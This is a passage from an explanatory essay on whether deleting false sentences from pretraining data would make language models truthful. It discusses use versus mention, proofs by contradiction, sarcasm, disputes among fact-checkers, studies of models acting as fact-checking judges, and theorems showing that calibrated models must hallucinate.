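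A filter could also check each sentence of a novel against the story instead of the world, but the same postscripts contain two cases that make this difficult. In one, the stories place Watson's single war wound in his shoulder in one passage and in his leg in another. Lewis came to prefer the view that each location is true in the stories but their conjunction is not, which is hard to turn into a rule for deletion. In the other, the narrator of an Australian song, Ugly Dave, boasts ever more wildly of his skill as a stockman. His boasts are false even within the song, but a filter that removed them would remove the song itself.

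### Quotation

We *use* a word when we talk about the world with it, and *mention* it when we talk about the word itself. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. In a broader sense, people also mention claims when they report or discuss what somebody else said. Nobody can refute a myth without mentioning it, so the writers who do most to correct falsehoods also repeat them.

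Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, measured how often language models confuse use with mention. They collected 1,826 pairs of a hateful or misinforming statement and a reply that opposed it. One statement called a COVID vaccine "an experimental gene therapy", and the reply repeated that phrase to say it was inaccurate. The longest run of words that a reply shared with its target averaged 3.44 words.

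The researchers asked GPT-4, the best model they tested, whether each text used or mentioned the problematic language. It mistook mention for use in 20.00% of the replies to hate speech and 23.44% of the replies to misinformation. They also asked it to detect misinformation, which is closer to a truth filter's job. It caught 91.98% of the misinforming statements but also flagged 10.21% of the rebuttals. GPT-3.5 flagged 22.11% of the rebuttals. An older, specialised fake-news classifier flagged 97.93% of them, so it would have deleted nearly every rebuttal along with the errors.

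GPT-4 was more likely to wrongly flag a rebuttal if it contained words such as "vaccine" and "gene", and less likely if it used strong words such as "fake" or "lying". A filter with this bias would tend to keep angry denunciations and remove calm explanations of how a vaccine works, which are probably more useful. GPT-4 also flagged 25.00% of the misinformation rebuttals that contained quotation marks, compared with 9.84% of the rest. The researchers suggest that people who quote verbatim tend to repeat harsher language because the quotation marks let them distance themselves from it.

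The researchers then tried to teach GPT-4 the distinction in the prompt. They gave it a definition with an instruction, or a few worked examples, or both together with a request to reason step by step:

| Prompt for GPT-4 | Rebuttals wrongly flagged | Misinformation caught |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10.21% | 91.98% |
| Definition and instruction | 7.33% | 89.57% |
| Worked examples | 5.28% | 86.09% |
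| Both, with step-by-step reasoning | 4.18% | 89.57% |

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 misinforming statements and 1,000 rebuttals, and GPT-4 performs as it did in this test. With the basic prompt, 80 misinforming statements and 898 rebuttals survive. With the most elaborate prompt, 104 misinforming statements and 958 rebuttals survive. The elaborate prompt therefore saves 60 more rebuttals but lets through 24 more misinforming statements. A developer could reasonably choose either, since rebuttals far outnumber misinformation with both. These results show that a filter does damage when it doesn't distinguish mentioning a claim from asserting it. But a few paragraphs of instruction prevent much of that damage, so the results don't rule out using a model as a filter.

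A later paper, *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026), tests whether a system can distinguish using a slur from condemning its use when the slur itself gives no clue. It pairs sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, that contain the same slur. One sentence uses the slur against a woman and the other condemns calling her that. A system gets credit for a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly. The best of five simple classifiers labelled 93% of the sentences correctly but only 82% of the pairs. A frontier language model got everything right, but Yadav and Bhardwaj call its score an optimistic ceiling because the same model had helped to write the test and the sentences followed templates.

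### Suppositions

Mathematicians write down false sentences on purpose whenever they prove something by contradiction. The standard proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction goes like this:

1. Suppose √2 = p/q, where p and q are whole numbers with no common factor.
2. Then p² = 2q².
3. So p² is even, and therefore p is even. Write p = 2r.
4. Then 4r² = 2q², so q² = 2r², and q is even too.
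5. But now p and q have the common factor 2, which contradicts step 1.
6. So √2 is not a fraction.

The supposition in step 1 is false, and no positive whole numbers satisfy step 2. In step 4, "q is even" isn't about anything, because there is no such number as q, just as there is no king for Strawson's example sentence about the present king of France to be about. Step 6 contains the only unconditional claim about √2, which follows only because the earlier steps lead to a contradiction.

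The word "suppose" occurs once, at the start. Each later step is a complete sentence in a work of nonfiction, so under Geach's presumption we would read it as an assertion. A program that reads one sentence at a time can't detect that step 4 still depends on step 1. It needs to track where a supposition begins and where the writer drops it, and in a long proof those points may be pages apart, with other suppositions nested between them.

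A historian who writes "If Napoleon had won at Waterloo, he would soon have faced another coalition" asserts the whole conditional, not that he won or that he faced another coalition, so a filter should check the conditional. The simplest logical treatment is useless here because it counts any conditional with a false "if" clause as true, including "If Napoleon had won at Waterloo, the Moon would have exploded." On Lewis's theory, which resembles his account of fiction, the historian's sentence is true if Napoleon soon faces another coalition in the worlds where he wins that are otherwise most like ours. No archive can settle that directly, so historians argue from ordinary facts about the allies' armies and finances.

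Some writers present a hypothetical as fact. In the early 1930s Winston Churchill published an essay called "If Lee Had Not Won the Battle of Gettysburg". Lee lost that battle, but Churchill wrote as a historian in a world where Lee had won, speculating about what might have happened otherwise. A filter that matched sentences with the historical record would keep the wrong ones, because much of what this historian reports as fact is false in our world and the defeat he imagines really happened.

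### Sarcasm and exaggeration

A sarcastic writer asserts roughly the opposite of what the words literally mean. Sarcasm is harder to filter than fiction or proof because writers often give no sign of it on the page. A filter for literal truth deletes "Sure, and the Moon is made of cheese", a harmless reply that the writer uses to reject a falsehood. It also keeps "Oh yes, of course the Earth is round" when someone writes it with a sneer on a flat-Earth forum, where the sentence is harmful because it conveys that the Earth is flat.

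Writers use sentences like "Great idea, that always works" both sincerely and sarcastically, and neither people nor models can reliably tell which is meant without context. As with "We won last night", anyone who sees only the words has to judge every copy alike. For sarcasm, the useful context may be the previous comment or what the same person usually writes. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) notes that studies of Reddit keep finding both important. Web corpora often separate a comment from its thread, and they seldom include its author's history.

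According to *Sarc7* (2025), which introduced a test based on seven types of sarcasm, language models generally handle sarcasm poorly because it depends on the speaker's intention, tone and shared background. *RAM-SD* (2026) says large models get the best results in the field, but lists sensitivity to prompt wording and trouble with cultural nuance as remaining problems. Both can be right, since the best system available may still be unreliable. Both papers draw on evaluations of models from 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better. The survey adds that detection gets worse when a system moves from countries where English is most people's first language to countries where it is widely used as a second one, so a filter with that weakness would make more mistakes on sarcasm from India than on sarcasm from Australia.

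Exaggeration causes similar disagreements. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two models disagreed about a post that said "Kill it with fire!" about a government body. Gemma 4 classed it as hyperbole and therefore safe, while Qwen3.5 classed it as incitement to violence. That test concerned threats, but a truth filter would also have to determine whether "I've told you a million times" is meant literally.

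### Three rules and eight passages

A developer could turn the idea of removing falsehoods into at least three different rules. One deletes every false sentence, including quoted sentences and the clauses that follow "suppose". Another deletes a sentence only if its writer asserts something false with it. The strictest deletes any document that contains a false sentence. Here is what each would do with the kinds of text discussed so far, assuming that it never makes a mistake:

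| Passage | Drop false sentences | Drop false assertions | Drop documents with a false sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel: "Holmes took a cab from Baker Street to Paddington." | deletes it, and most of the plot | keeps it | deletes the novel |
| News: The minister told reporters, "Unemployment has halved." (It has risen.) | deletes the quotation | keeps it | deletes the report |
| Fact-check: "Myth: Humans use ten percent of their brains. In fact, scans show activity throughout." | deletes the myth, keeps the reply | keeps both | deletes the fact-check |
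| Proof: "Suppose √2 = p/q …" | deletes the supposition | keeps it | deletes the proof |
| Counterfactual: "Suppose Napoleon wins at Waterloo. A new coalition marches on Paris." | deletes the scenario | keeps it, if the conditional is sound | deletes the essay |
| Sarcastic reply: "Sure, and the Moon is made of cheese." | deletes it | keeps it | deletes the thread |
| Exam: "Which is true? (A) The Sun travels round the Earth. (B) The Earth travels round the Sun." | deletes option A | keeps both | deletes the exam |
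| Health page: "Antibiotics cure the common cold." | deletes it | deletes it | deletes the page |

Only the health page is the kind of text the proposal was meant to remove, and only the assertion rule singles it out. The two literal rules treat a refutation the same way as the error it refutes. After the first rule is applied, the fact-check contains only the statement that scans show activity throughout the brain, so neither a reader nor a predictor could learn from it that anyone thought otherwise. The exam is left with one option, and the proof begins with a consequence of an assumption that has been removed.

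A less strict literal rule would judge only whole sentences. It would keep "The minister said that unemployment had halved", because he did say so, but it would still delete the myth from a fact-check and the wrong option from an exam. It would also have to settle whether sentences about Sherlock Holmes are false. If Strawson was right that a sentence about someone who never existed is neither true nor false, the filter would keep most of the Holmes stories but delete Napoleon's invented conversations from *War and Peace*.

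The document rule is simpler to run but much more destructive. If each sentence has probability e of being false, independently of the others, the rule keeps a document of n sentences with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When one sentence in a hundred is false, it keeps 37% of documents with 100 sentences. When one in a thousand is false, it keeps 90% of those documents but fewer than 1% of books with 5,000 sentences. Real falsehoods cluster in bad documents, so the rule would keep more than the formula predicts. It would still remove long works more often than short ones, especially histories of science, court judgments and textbooks that discuss common errors.

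The assertion rule avoids all this, but it leaves unasserted false sentences in the corpus. Pretraining adds up the loss for every token, whether or not anyone asserted the sentence it belongs to. If 20 of the 70 copies of the ten-percent myth in the earlier corpus come from people rejecting it, a perfect assertion filter removes only the other 50. That leaves 20 copies of the myth and 30 of the truth, so the best predictor that ignores context still gives the myth a probability of 40%.

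Context reduces that figure only if it comes before the myth. Suppose half of the 20 writers begin with a warning such as "Myth:", while the other half state the myth and then refute it. A predictor uses the preceding tokens, so it can learn to predict the myth after the warning. Without the warning, the training text contains 10 copies of the myth and 30 of the truth, so the predictor gives the myth a probability of 25%. A model that picks its words in proportion to these probabilities would begin with the myth a quarter of the time. It might then refute the myth, as those 10 writers did, but a user who stops it after one sentence gets a falsehood even though nobody in the corpus asserted one.

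A filter cannot remove all false strings without also removing the refutations and proofs that contain them. If it keeps those texts, the predictor can still learn the false strings in them.

### A model as the judge

Defenders of filtering can accept the dilemma and choose the assertion rule. They can argue that the filter needs no formal definition of assertion if a capable language model can identify from context what a passage's writer is committed to. The evidence for this is fairly good. In 2024, prompting reduced GPT-4's error rate on rebuttals to about 4%, and models have improved a great deal since. The perfect score that Yadav and Bhardwaj report overstates the model's ability, but it suggests that distinguishing use from mention is no longer difficult in clear cases. The filter also doesn't have to be perfect to shift the balance between a myth and its correction.

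Developers pretrain on trillions of words, and having a frontier model read all of them is expensive. Small classifiers are cheaper, but they are the systems that failed on one slur pair in five and flagged nearly every rebuttal as fake news. A developer could have a large model label a sample and train a small one on the labels, but the small one would have to infer each writer's intention from whatever surface clues it had learned.

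The reply also means that a truth filter estimates who is asserting what instead of sorting true text from false. Sometimes it also has to choose whose assertions count, since the minister in the news report did assert a falsehood even though the reporter didn't. The filter removes the minister's words if they come from his own press release but keeps them if they come from the newspaper. The filtered corpus still contains the myth, the minister's statistic and the Sun travelling round the Earth, so the developer can't promise that the model has never seen them.

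A model used as a filter can recognise sarcasm, refutation and pretence only if it has learned about them, presumably from text that contains all three and sincere falsehoods too. If it can then pick out the false assertions in a corpus, unfiltered text was enough to teach it the difference, so a lack of clean text can't be the whole reason why models state falsehoods. If it can't pick them out because it has learned common myths as facts, it will make its worst mistakes on the most widespread ones. For example, a filter that accepts the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains will keep the pages that assert it and delete the corrections as false.

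## Who decides when a claim is contested?

A filter needs a *judge*, a person or program that decides whether each assertion is true. Any competent judge will reject the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains. But people also write about questions the evidence hasn't settled, questions on which the experts are wrong, events that haven't happened yet, and matters no evidence could settle.

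### Four kinds of contested claim

Some scientific questions are still open when people write about them. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that said the virus behind COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, citing continuing investigations, and the origin of the virus is still in dispute. A training filter that applied the same rule in February would have deleted one side of an unresolved question. To reverse that, the developer would have had to restore the text and retrain the model, whereas Facebook only had to drop the rule.

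On other questions the experts agree and later change their minds. In June 1984 two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, reported in *The Lancet* that most of their ulcer patients had a curved bacterium in the stomach, and suggested that it might help cause the disease. Most doctors at the time blamed stress and excess acid. Ten years later an American expert panel recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients, and in 2005 Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize. A filter in 1984 would probably have deleted claims that bacteria cause ulcers and kept the pages about stress. Bacteria were already causing ulcers then, so a filter for truth should have done the opposite. But anyone judging the claims in 1984 could only have relied on the experts of the time. In practice, a truth filter removes claims that contradict expert opinion, which is usually right, though nobody can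 tell in advance where it is wrong.

Philosophers since Aristotle have disputed whether a forecast is true or false before the event. In the second half of 2021, a popular article warned that America faced an "engineered famine" that winter because of lockdowns and vaccine mandates. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) used it as an example of a false or misleading article, a label based on the most common verdict of the professional fact-checkers hired for the study. A filter that used those verdicts would have deleted the article before winter came. No famine followed, and the claim that a famine was being engineered was about the present, so a judge could check it. But a judge that deletes forecasts because they seem far-fetched could also have deleted a January 2020 prediction that a new virus would soon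 close schools around the world.

Waiting doesn't settle value judgements. In a 2014 column the American politician Ben Carson wrote that anyone caught in voter fraud "should be immediately deported and have his citizenship revoked". No fact makes that true or false, so a filter that deletes only false claims would have kept it. A filter that demands evidence for every sentence would have deleted it, along with every opposing opinion. The fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact checked a factual claim instead, that Carson had said illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found that they still disagreed. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim mostly true, but PolitiFact took it to include any American and rated it mostly false.

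Fact-checkers have labels for claims they can't settle. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) tests AI agents on *AVeriTeC*, a set of claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. *AVeriTeC* has one label for too little evidence and another for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. A filter has to turn every label into "keep" or "delete", and the answer can change within days. On 9 April 2021, Snopes rated as unproven the claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID vaccine shortly before his heart attack. PolitiFact rated it false three days later.

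### How often do fact-checkers agree?

Professional fact-checkers often disagree about the same material. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had three of them research 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. All three gave the same rating (true, misleading, false or can't tell) to 49.3% of the articles. Only two agreed on another 42.0%, and all three differed on the remaining 8.7%.

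Two of these fact-checkers picked at random would therefore have agreed about 63% of the time. The researchers reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Together, these figures imply that the fact-checkers would have agreed about 41% of the time by chance, since (0.63 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) is roughly 0.38. The fact-checkers also scored each article's accuracy on numerical scales, and those scores correlated at 0.69 for nonpolitical articles but only 0.56 for political ones. Aslett and colleagues found a similar kappa of 0.42 among fact-checkers who rated popular articles soon after publication.

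Comparisons of published verdicts show much more agreement. Lee and colleagues matched 749 Snopes claims with similar ones at PolitiFact and found identical ratings for 69.6%. They then read the other 228 pairs and attributed almost all the differences to finer rating scales, a different focus, slightly different claims or later evidence. They found only one real contradiction, over Carson. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared verdicts from PolitiFact and the *Washington Post* on statements by Donald Trump. The two outlets agreed almost completely on whether a statement was false, but only moderately on how deceptive it was.

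Published verdicts probably overstate how well judges would agree on a whole corpus, because fact-checking organisations choose what to check. The *Post* and PolitiFact overlapped on only one in ten of the statements that Lim (2018) examined in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, and they agreed less on ambiguous statements than on obvious truths and falsehoods. Fact-checkers' verdicts also aren't always independent, since PolitiFact's article on DMX cited the one from Snopes. A filter can't skip the hard cases, so the kappas of about 0.4 are a better guide to how well judges would agree on news. Ordinary web pages are probably easier to judge than articles that Facebook had flagged as suspect.

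A pretraining corpus is too large for people to check. Duke Reporters' Lab (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on 1 June 2026. PolitiFact published 10,710 fact-checks between January 2016 and August 2022, or about 1,600 a year. At that pace, all 437 projects together would check about 700,000 claims a year, while a corpus contains trillions of words. People can set the rules and review samples, but a model has to label most of the claims.

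### How accurate are models as judges?

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models, all released by early 2025, could reproduce PolitiFact's six ratings, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire". It compared the models on 6,137 claims using *macro F1*. For each rating, this score combines how often the model matched PolitiFact when the model gave that rating with how often it matched when PolitiFact gave it. The score is the average of the six results, and a perfect score is 1.

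Answering from memory, the standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Models that reason at length before answering did not consistently do better. Where they improved on a comparable standard model, the average gain was 0.06, and one Google model scored 0.03 lower. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and that of its smaller version by 0.35, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search.

The six ratings make the task harder than filtering, since a model loses credit for rating a "False" claim "Pants on Fire" even though a filter would delete it either way. But the results with search overstate the models' ability. In 46% of its answers, GPT-4o linked to the PolitiFact article that contained the verdict. In another condition, the researchers gave models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, and the best score rose to 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so this mostly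 tested whether a model could find the right summary and copy the answer.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tested models on claims from AI-written research reports, for which a search was unlikely to find a ready-made verdict. Their agent, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report, plans searches and summarises the documents it finds. It then puts detailed questions to each document, and repeats the process until it has enough evidence or reaches its budget. The researchers compared it with other checkers on 621 claims, which each checker had to classify as supported or unsupported:

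| Checker | Model | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore, which reads search snippets | GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | negligible |
| FIRE, which searches repeatedly | GPT-4.1 | 58.5% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher, a general research agent | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten related claims at a time | GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% | – |

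Even with GPT-5, the agent rejected about 8% of the supported claims. The test may also favour the agent, because experts had revised the answer key after reviewing its verdicts. On two older test sets, its verdicts matched the labels 84.6% and 82.0% of the time, and a review of the mismatches raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7% and 93.0%. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that about 16% of the examples drawn from 14 fact-checking benchmarks were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, which was enough to change the ranking of models. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

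### Errors in a million claims

As an illustration, take a judge more accurate than any in the table. Of one million claims, 2% are false, and the judge is right 95% of the time on true and false claims alike:

| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removed | 19,000 | 49,000 | 68,000 |
| Kept | 1,000 | 931,000 | 932,000 |

Of the claims it removes, 72% are true, because true claims were so much more common to begin with. If f is the share of false claims and a is the judge's accuracy, the true share of what it removes is:

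(1 − f)(1 − a) / [(1 − f)(1 − a) + f·a]

Suppose a fraction f of the claims are false, and a judge with accuracy a on both true and false claims deletes the ones it labels false. The judge deletes more true claims than false ones if f is less than 1 − a. With 95% accuracy, this happens when fewer than 5% of the claims are false.

The filter still does what its developer wanted, since it cuts the false share of the corpus from 2% to about 0.1% and keeps 95% of the true claims. The developer could instead delete only the claims that the judge rates most likely to be false. If that caught half of the false claims and wrongly removed 0.5% of the true ones, the filter would delete 10,000 false claims and 4,900 true ones, but it would leave the other 10,000 false claims in the corpus.

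These figures assume the judge makes its mistakes at random. Suppose half of the 20,000 false claims are one-off errors and the rest are ten popular myths with 1,000 copies each. A judge with random errors leaves about 50 copies of each myth. A second judge has learned one myth as fact but catches every other falsehood, so it leaves all 1,000 copies of that myth. Both judges catch 95% of the false claims. But if the corpus also contains 400 corrections of that myth, the first judge keeps about 380 of them and the second deletes them all. The best predictor's probability for the myth, 71% before filtering, falls to 12% after the first judge's filtering and rises to 100% after the second's.

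Models that learned from similar text tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that this tendency is stronger among more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Wrong answers coincide more easily in multiple choice because there are only a few options. Still, a developer can't count on a vote to remove widely repeated falsehoods, which may well do more harm in training than one-off errors.

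### Does a truth filter need a truthful model?

These difficulties lead to a circularity argument against filtering for truth at scale:

1. The filter needs a judge that can reliably distinguish true claims from false ones.
2. The corpus is too large for people to check, so the judge must be a model.
3. A model that can judge reliably is already free of the errors that the filter is supposed to prevent.
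4. A developer who has such a model doesn't need the filter, and a developer who lacks one can't build it.

Musk's plan to have Grok correct the text for its own successor is an obvious target.

The best reply rejects the third step. A model may repeat a myth when it answers from memory but might recognise the myth if it can search, compare sources and spend longer on the question. The judge needs to be reliable only under those conditions, and the model trained on the filtered text could then answer correctly without them. A weaker model could therefore filter data for a stronger one.

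The gains from search support this reply, although GPT-4o got part of its gain by finding PolitiFact's own verdicts. Huang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They had three agents judge claims alone, then had each agent review another's verdicts and evidence. In every pairing, the verdicts after review were more accurate than the reviewed agent's own, even when the reviewer was the weaker of the two. However, they did not train a model on text cleaned this way.

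PhD-level specialists also improved, from 60.8% accuracy when working alone on claims from their own fields to 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing the agents' verdicts. These scores come from a hidden set of claims with known answers. Because 120 of the 143 claims were planted errors, rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists' first score therefore mainly reflects how many planted errors they accepted, and their final score is less impressive than it looks. When a specialist was right at first and the agent was wrong, the specialist switched to the wrong answer only about one time in six. But in 11.2% of cases both were wrong at the start, and the review corrected none of them. Review depends on disagreement, so it can't be expected to catch a falsehood that every judge has learned.

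Searching online can also mislead people. In five experiments between 2019 and 2021, Aslett and colleagues asked people to judge recent news articles with or without searching online. In the first, people encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. In the second, people judged an article before and after searching. When the article was false or misleading, 17.6% of those who had first rated it correctly changed their answer to true, while 5.8% of those who had first rated it true changed their answer to false or misleading.

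The researchers suggest that people encountered *data voids*, topics on which a search finds little except unreliable pages. For the famine article, 63% of searches with the phrase "engineered famine" returned at least one unreliable result, compared with none of those that used "famine" without "engineered". A well-designed agent may choose better search terms than these participants did, and searching also made people more likely to believe true news. But a judge with search still depends on the pages it finds, so the developer who chooses which sources it relies on also decides much of what it will delete.

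The reply is strongest for claims that reliable sources have settled, such as the ten-percent myth, and much weaker for contested claims. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFact-Eval can check a claim only against existing literature and can't run an experiment when that literature doesn't address the claim or is divided. In 1984 a judge with a complete medical library would have found many books that attributed ulcers to acid and stress, and very little about bacteria. A more thorough search would only have made it more confident in the wrong answer. A developer could tell the judge to delete only claims that contradict settled knowledge and keep the rest, perhaps rewritten as reports of what someone said. Such a filter would keep open questions, forecasts and value judgements, including any falsehoods among them. But it could still have deleted Marshall and Warren's suggestion, because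 most doctors in 1984 thought the cause of ulcers was settled.

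## Would a model trained only on true sentences say only true things?

Even if a perfect filter left only true sentences in the corpus, a model trained on it could still state falsehoods, because it has to give probabilities to sentences it has never seen. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". The model may give a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat", although nothing in the corpus shows whether she owns one.

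A predictor could avoid the error by memorising the two sentences and never producing anything else. If it gives each sentence 50%, its average loss is 0.69 per sentence, the lowest possible on this corpus. A predictor that has learned only that a name comes first and a possession last gives 25% to each of the four combinations, for a loss of 1.39. But if the next document is a true report that Max owns a car, the memoriser's loss is infinite, while the other predictor's loss is still 1.39. To do well on new text, a predictor must give some probability to sentences it hasn't seen, and many of those will be false.

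### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) derives a lower limit on how much probability must go to unseen sentences that state arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody can work out from other facts. Its example is a report that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is not arbitrary, because anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic can work it out.

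The proof makes five main assumptions:

- The training documents are independent samples from a fixed body of language, and the world doesn't change.
- Each document states at most one arbitrary claim, and all the claims in the training text are true.
- Among the possible claims, falsehoods far outnumber truths.
- Once we have seen the training text, every claim that is absent from it is equally likely to be true. (Other versions of the theorem relax this.)
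- The model writes without a prompt.

The model must also be *calibrated*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if the claims it produces with any given probability have that same probability, on average, in the language that the training text came from. Log loss favours calibration, because a model that gives one group of texts too much probability overall can lower its loss by scaling down that group's probabilities.

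Suppose a corpus has 10,000 sentences that each give somebody's birthday. Of these, 8,000 are about 500 celebrities, and the other 2,000 are about people who appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. To estimate how likely the next sentence is to give a birthday that isn't in the corpus, hide one of the 10,000 at random and look for its birthday in the rest. The birthday will be missing in 2,000 cases out of 10,000, so the estimate is 20%. This is the *Good–Turing estimate*, an idea of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953:

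M = (number of facts that appear exactly once) / (number of training examples)

The rest of the argument takes three steps:

1. A calibrated model gives claims that it hasn't seen about as much probability as they have in the language, which here is 20%.
2. Almost all of those claims are false, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and the training text gives no clue to the right one.
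3. The model therefore produces a false birthday in about 0.20 × 364/365 of its birthday sentences, or 19.9%.

The false sentences are mostly about people missing from the corpus. The model may correctly reproduce the birthdays it saw once, and their number matters only because it indicates how many others are missing. The 20% is a share of sentences, not people. In this corpus, 80% of the people appear just once, but they account for only a fifth of the text.

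In its exact form, the theorem subtracts some corrections from M. With probability at least 1 − δ,

g(H) ≥ M − Mis − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here g(H) is the share of the model's claims that are false, Mis measures how far the model is from calibration, e⁻ˢ is an upper limit on the ratio of truths to falsehoods, and n is the number of training documents. For 99% confidence, δ is 0.01, so the third term is 300 times e⁻ˢ. For birthdays, e⁻ˢ is 1/364, which makes the term 82 percentage points, far more than M. The theorem guarantees nothing about birthdays, so the 20% is only an estimate. The theorem works better for claims like the one about the sandwich, because false combinations of person, food, place and day vastly outnumber true ones.

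No general argument from calibration alone could raise the limit much above M. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple procedure that repeats facts from the training text most of the time and, with probability M, picks an unseen claim at random. This procedure would be useless as a language model, but it is close to calibrated and states falsehoods at a rate of at most M.

The theorem also gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times in the training text, or about systematic facts such as sums. Language models became notorious for inventing references to books and articles, yet most publications appear in many places, including indexes and their authors' web pages. If few publications appear only once in the training text, the theorem doesn't explain the invented references, and they must have another cause, such as a network's limited capacity to store titles.

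No one knows how many arbitrary facts appear only once in a real corpus. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about lunches and the like might be one-offs, but that is a guess. It is also hard to measure whether a real model is calibrated over claims, since people can word the same claim in countless ways. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real documents contain many connected facts, which might make models err less often than the theorem implies.

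### Generating and judging

A second argument covers more kinds of error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare writing a valid text with recognising one. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, and again assume that the training text contains no errors. They then imagine a test of labelling items as valid or as errors. Each item is equally likely to be a valid text, drawn as the training text was, or an error picked at random from E.

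Any language model can serve as the labeller. It labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If m is the share of items it labels wrongly, then the share of false or otherwise invalid texts it generates satisfies

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − c

The last term, c, is a mild measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to the texts it labels valid with the total probability that those texts have in the language. The proof deals separately with the two ways of mislabelling an item:

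- **An error labelled valid.** The test presents each particular error with probability 1/(2|E|). The model generates this one with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
- **A valid text labelled an error.** Suppose such texts make up a share v of the language, and so v/2 of the test. A calibrated model gives a total probability of about v to everything it labels an error. The valid texts in that group can use up at most |V|/|E| of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors, and it comes to about twice v/2.

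In the birthday corpus, a fifth of the valid test items would give birthdays missing from the model's training text. The model can't give any one of them a high probability, so it labels them errors. Because half the test items are valid, these mislabeled items make up 10% of the whole test, and doubling that gives the original 20%.

The labels in this theorem come from applying a fixed cut-off to the model's own probabilities. The result doesn't rule out a better judge, such as a model that can search for evidence. It is therefore consistent with the earlier reply that a developer could build a filter from a model that makes mistakes when it answers from memory.

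Mislabelling has causes besides missing facts, and Kalai and colleagues carry these over to generation too. One is using the wrong kind of model. A trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", its prediction depends only on "out of", so it is the same for both, although the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If the two openings are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, even if its training text contains no falsehoods.

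Counting letters causes similar trouble for newer models, because they receive text as tokens rather than letters. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in ten separate trials, though the right answer is one. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. DeepSeek-V3 could fail even if its training text contained no false sentences about the spelling of "DEEPSEEK", so deleting false sentences wouldn't have helped it.

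For arbitrary facts, the second argument also improves on the earlier theorem. It allows prompts, and its corrections are small enough to give a real guarantee about birthdays if the corpus is large. With 99% confidence, the error rate is at least

M − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − c

where N is the number of training examples and M now counts the questions whose answer appears exactly once. For 10,000 examples the third term is 90 percentage points, so the guarantee is still empty. But with 100 million examples, 20% of them one-offs, the corrections for a calibrated model add up to only two points, and it must give a false birthday at least 18% of the time. A matching upper limit shows that some calibrated model would err no more than about 20.1% of the time.

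Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026. It keeps the main theorems and addresses the filtering proposal almost directly. They call it a natural conjecture that removing errors from the corpus and adding admissions of ignorance would resolve most hallucinations, and conclude that it would not. They make an exception for a perfect predictor trained on an infinite amount of error-free text, which would produce no falsehoods because it would match the language exactly and the language contains none. The limits apply to large but finite corpora. They report that later experiments by other researchers largely confirm the relationship between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

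### Why doesn't the model say "I don't know"?

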